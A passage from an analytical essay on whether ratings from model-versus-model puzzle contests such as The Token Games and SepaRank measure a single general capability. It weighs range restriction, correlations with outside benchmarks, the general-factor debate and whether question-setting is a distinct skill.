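When ability varies more smoothly, a standard formula gives the expected fall. If r is the correlation in the full pool and u is the spread of ratings in the selected group divided by the spread in the full pool, the correlation in the group is

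ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter at every level. Halving the spread reduces a correlation of 0.80 to 0.55.

The scores published for The Token Games allow a direct check of whether the rating reflects one capability. The table compares all the models with only the highest-rated ones that have a score on the relevant test.

| Outside test | All models | Seven highest-rated | Five highest-rated |
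|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.72 | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| TextQuests | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Among seven models, the correlations with three of the five tests hold up fairly well or completely, but among the top five models, all five correlations are low. The spread of the top five ratings is slightly less than half that of the 14 models with scores on most tests, so the formula predicts correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6. The actual correlations are lower, but five models are too few to tell whether the difference is real. A correlation among five models is statistically distinguishable from chance only if the rating and the test put them in an identical order.

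The top two models show the problem more clearly. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.5 by 301 rating points, which predicts an 85% score in duels between them, and it stayed ahead in 97% of resamples. Yet GPT-5.5 scores higher on four of the five outside tests, including 77.5% against 65.0% on ARC-AGI, and GPT-5.4 leads by only 0.2 points on the fifth, TextQuests. Henniger and Poesia consider it an advantage that their contest separates the leading models more widely than GPQA does. But a wide gap is useful only if it corresponds to a difference that matters elsewhere, and the outside tests don't show one here.

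A wide spread of release dates has a similar effect to a wide range of ability. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so ratings from a contest that includes GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o alongside 2026 models will correlate with nearly every test, whatever the contest measures.

### Related models and the software-engineering result

The intervals in the first table treat every model as an independent case, although models from one developer share training data and methods. The 14 models with SWE-Bench Pro scores come from only six developers, and eight of them are Claude or GPT models.

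This affects the table's contrast between setting puzzles and answering them. Success at setting puzzles correlates 0.90 with ARC-AGI but 0.57 with SWE-Bench Pro, while success at answering them correlates 0.80 with both. Henniger and Poesia take the difference as a sign that the two roles reflect different skills, with setting closer to general reasoning than to coding.

Much of the contrast comes from the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 take the top three places on SWE-Bench Pro but rank fourth, sixth and eighth of the 14 as setters. Claude Haiku 4.5 is eighth on SWE-Bench Pro and 13th as a setter. Without these four models, the correlation between setting and SWE-Bench Pro rises from 0.57 to 0.72, and without GLM-5.2 as well it reaches 0.90. Some of this rise is expected, because removing models that fit a trend poorly strengthens the correlation. But the four Claude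 models may fit poorly for a shared reason, since their developer trains its models heavily for software engineering and they tend to write safe puzzles.

The contrast also depends on how the roles are scored. An appendix to the same paper uses separate Elo ratings for each role instead of shares of turns. The ratings for answering correlate more strongly with ARC-AGI than the ratings for setting do (0.90 against 0.84), and slightly less strongly with SWE-Bench Pro (0.68 against 0.72). The claim that setting questions measures reasoning and answering them measures coding is therefore weak.

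### The case for a general factor

If models differ mainly in one general capability, a contest rating could reflect it even though the contest involves only puzzles. The idea of a single general capability comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, explained the pattern.

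Researchers look for such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In human tests, this sum typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The share is usually higher for AI models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 65.6%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten tests. Krakauer's figure for AI models is 90%, but it comes from only 19 models and five tests.

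Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 tests into one scale. The index estimates the relative difficulty of the tests from the scores of models that took several of them, then gives models more credit for doing well on harder tests. This resembles a Rasch model with whole tests in place of questions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a model's index score predicts its scores on the individual tests well.

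SepaRank provides similar evidence for a contest. Han and colleagues extracted the main common factor from a set of tests and found that it correlated 0.95 with SepaRank scores when models could reason before answering. This was as high as the factor's correlation with any of the individual tests. However, the pool had 11 models, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5.

### The case against one capability

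Test scores can correlate strongly even when no general ability exists. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that Spearman's pattern can arise if each test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities. If each test uses a random 73% of these abilities, all equally important, two tests share on average 73% of the abilities that each one uses. Their scores then have a correlation of 0.73, which matches Epoch AI's median. Krakauer also describes a theory in which separate abilities become correlated because progress in one helps the others develop.

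AI developers could produce the same pattern deliberately. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, from a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Test scores look much the same either way, but a model with a high rating should do well on unfamiliar tasks if the deep explanation is right, and only on those similar to what its developer has worked on if the contingent one is.

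Epoch AI's data provide some evidence for the contingent explanation. The general factor captured about half the variance, and the next component combined good performance on tasks that require acting on a computer with weaker performance on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that best fitted this description were all Claude models, so the analysis calls the component "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, but it matches the way Claude models stand out on SWE-Bench Pro in the Token Games comparison.

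Part of the general factor also comes from progress over time. When Krakauer removed the trend in scores by release date, the share of variance the factor explained fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the five tests stayed positive, so newer models being better at everything explains only part of the factor.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The 64% figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. With so few models, a single factor would explain roughly 60% of the variance by chance even if the four tests were unrelated.

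His other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations turn negative once the general factor is removed, averaging −0.24. That average is almost inevitable, because when five tests contribute about equally to a common factor, what remains after removing it sums to roughly zero, which forces an average correlation near −0.25. The exceptions are more informative, since competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code. These two pairs are also the most closely correlated when only the time trend is removed.

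A single overall score can also hide differences between the best models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since set a new record of 174. Someone choosing a model to write code would still need the separate scores. The order of models in Game Arena similarly depends on the game.

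*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates. Like those for Elo ratings, these estimates can't show whether one number is enough to describe a model's capabilities.

If a model saw a fixed test's questions during training, which is called contamination, its score is too high, and a contest with new questions will disagree with the test. A lower correlation between the two could then mean that the contest is the better measure. Shared training data, however, can raise correlations. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers optimise for known tests, neither of which has a close equivalent when psychologists test people.

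*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues on philosophical grounds against ranking all intelligent beings on one line. It holds that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability, and that failure on an apparently easy task doesn't disprove it. This matters for duels because a stump is often a single odd failure. Finding many such failures provides real information about the opponent, but not necessarily about its general capability.

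Strong correlations across all tests also make it hard to show that a contest measures any particular ability. Ratings from a mathematics contest should correlate more strongly with mathematics tests than with others, but Epoch AI's medians suggest a difference of only about 0.1, which is too small to detect reliably with fewer than 20 models. Marro and colleagues compared their answering ratings only with mathematics competitions, so we can't tell from their results whether the ratings reflect mathematical ability or general capability.

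### Whether setting questions is part of the capability

The argument for including question-setting in the rating is that writing a good hard question requires understanding the subject. Henniger and Poesia add that it tests creativity. Xu and colleagues give question-setting half the weight in MathDuels because they consider constructing problems as important as solving them.

Two problems by GPT-5.2 illustrate the skill of setting hard problems. One used advanced topology, but 17 of 19 models solved it because the method was clear to any model that recognised the terms. The other, stated in two sentences, asked how many ways there are to colour the corners of a 12-sided figure under a few constraints, treating rotations and reflections as the same. Only 11 of 19 solved it. Xu and colleagues conclude that good setters hide the structure a solver needs to find, while weak ones reuse textbook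 templates. Letting answerers run code reduced their error rate only from 25.0% to 21.1%, so most of the difficulty wasn't calculation.

The opposing view is that setting questions is a separate skill of predicting what other models will get wrong. Marro and colleagues' doubts about setting strength, described earlier, fit this view. Han and colleagues agree that setters need to understand other models' abilities and intentions, but they consider this understanding to be part of intelligence and expect it to correlate with the general factor.

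In SepaRank, modelling opponents matters for answerers too. When the rules revealed who had set each question, GPT-5.5 used one setter's past answers to predict a new one. The setter, named Judy, had answered "no" to earlier questions about lists that didn't include her name, and the new question was of the same kind. This skill is different from knowing the answer to a question about mathematics or code.

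Opponent modelling seems to play a smaller part in the other contests. MathDuels gives setters no chance to target an opponent. The Token Games does, but setters whose valid puzzles stumped their opponents more often also tended to have higher average failure rates among three models that attempted the puzzles outside the duels (rank correlation 0.99). Answerers also did no better on puzzles from their own developer's models, which suggests that shared training gave them no special insight into those puzzles.

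These averages suggest that the differences between setters in The Token Games mostly reflect how hard their puzzles are in general. The averages could hide some targeting, because each setter faced 17 opponents and a puzzle tailored to one may also be hard for others.

Even so, setting questions could require an ability that answering them doesn't. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creative work and found a common factor that explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the analysis controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If writing original questions draws on the same creativity, that would help explain why the best answerers aren't always the best setters. But the analysis controlled for only one measure of reasoning, so the creativity factor may still include other parts of general capability.

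Organisers could separate these explanations by having each setter write two batches of questions, one with a record of one opponent's past answers and one without. If the record made the questions harder for that opponent but not for unfamiliar models, the gain would come from modelling the opponent. Organisers could then compare the setters' results without the record to their creativity and reasoning scores to see which of those abilities question-setting depends on.
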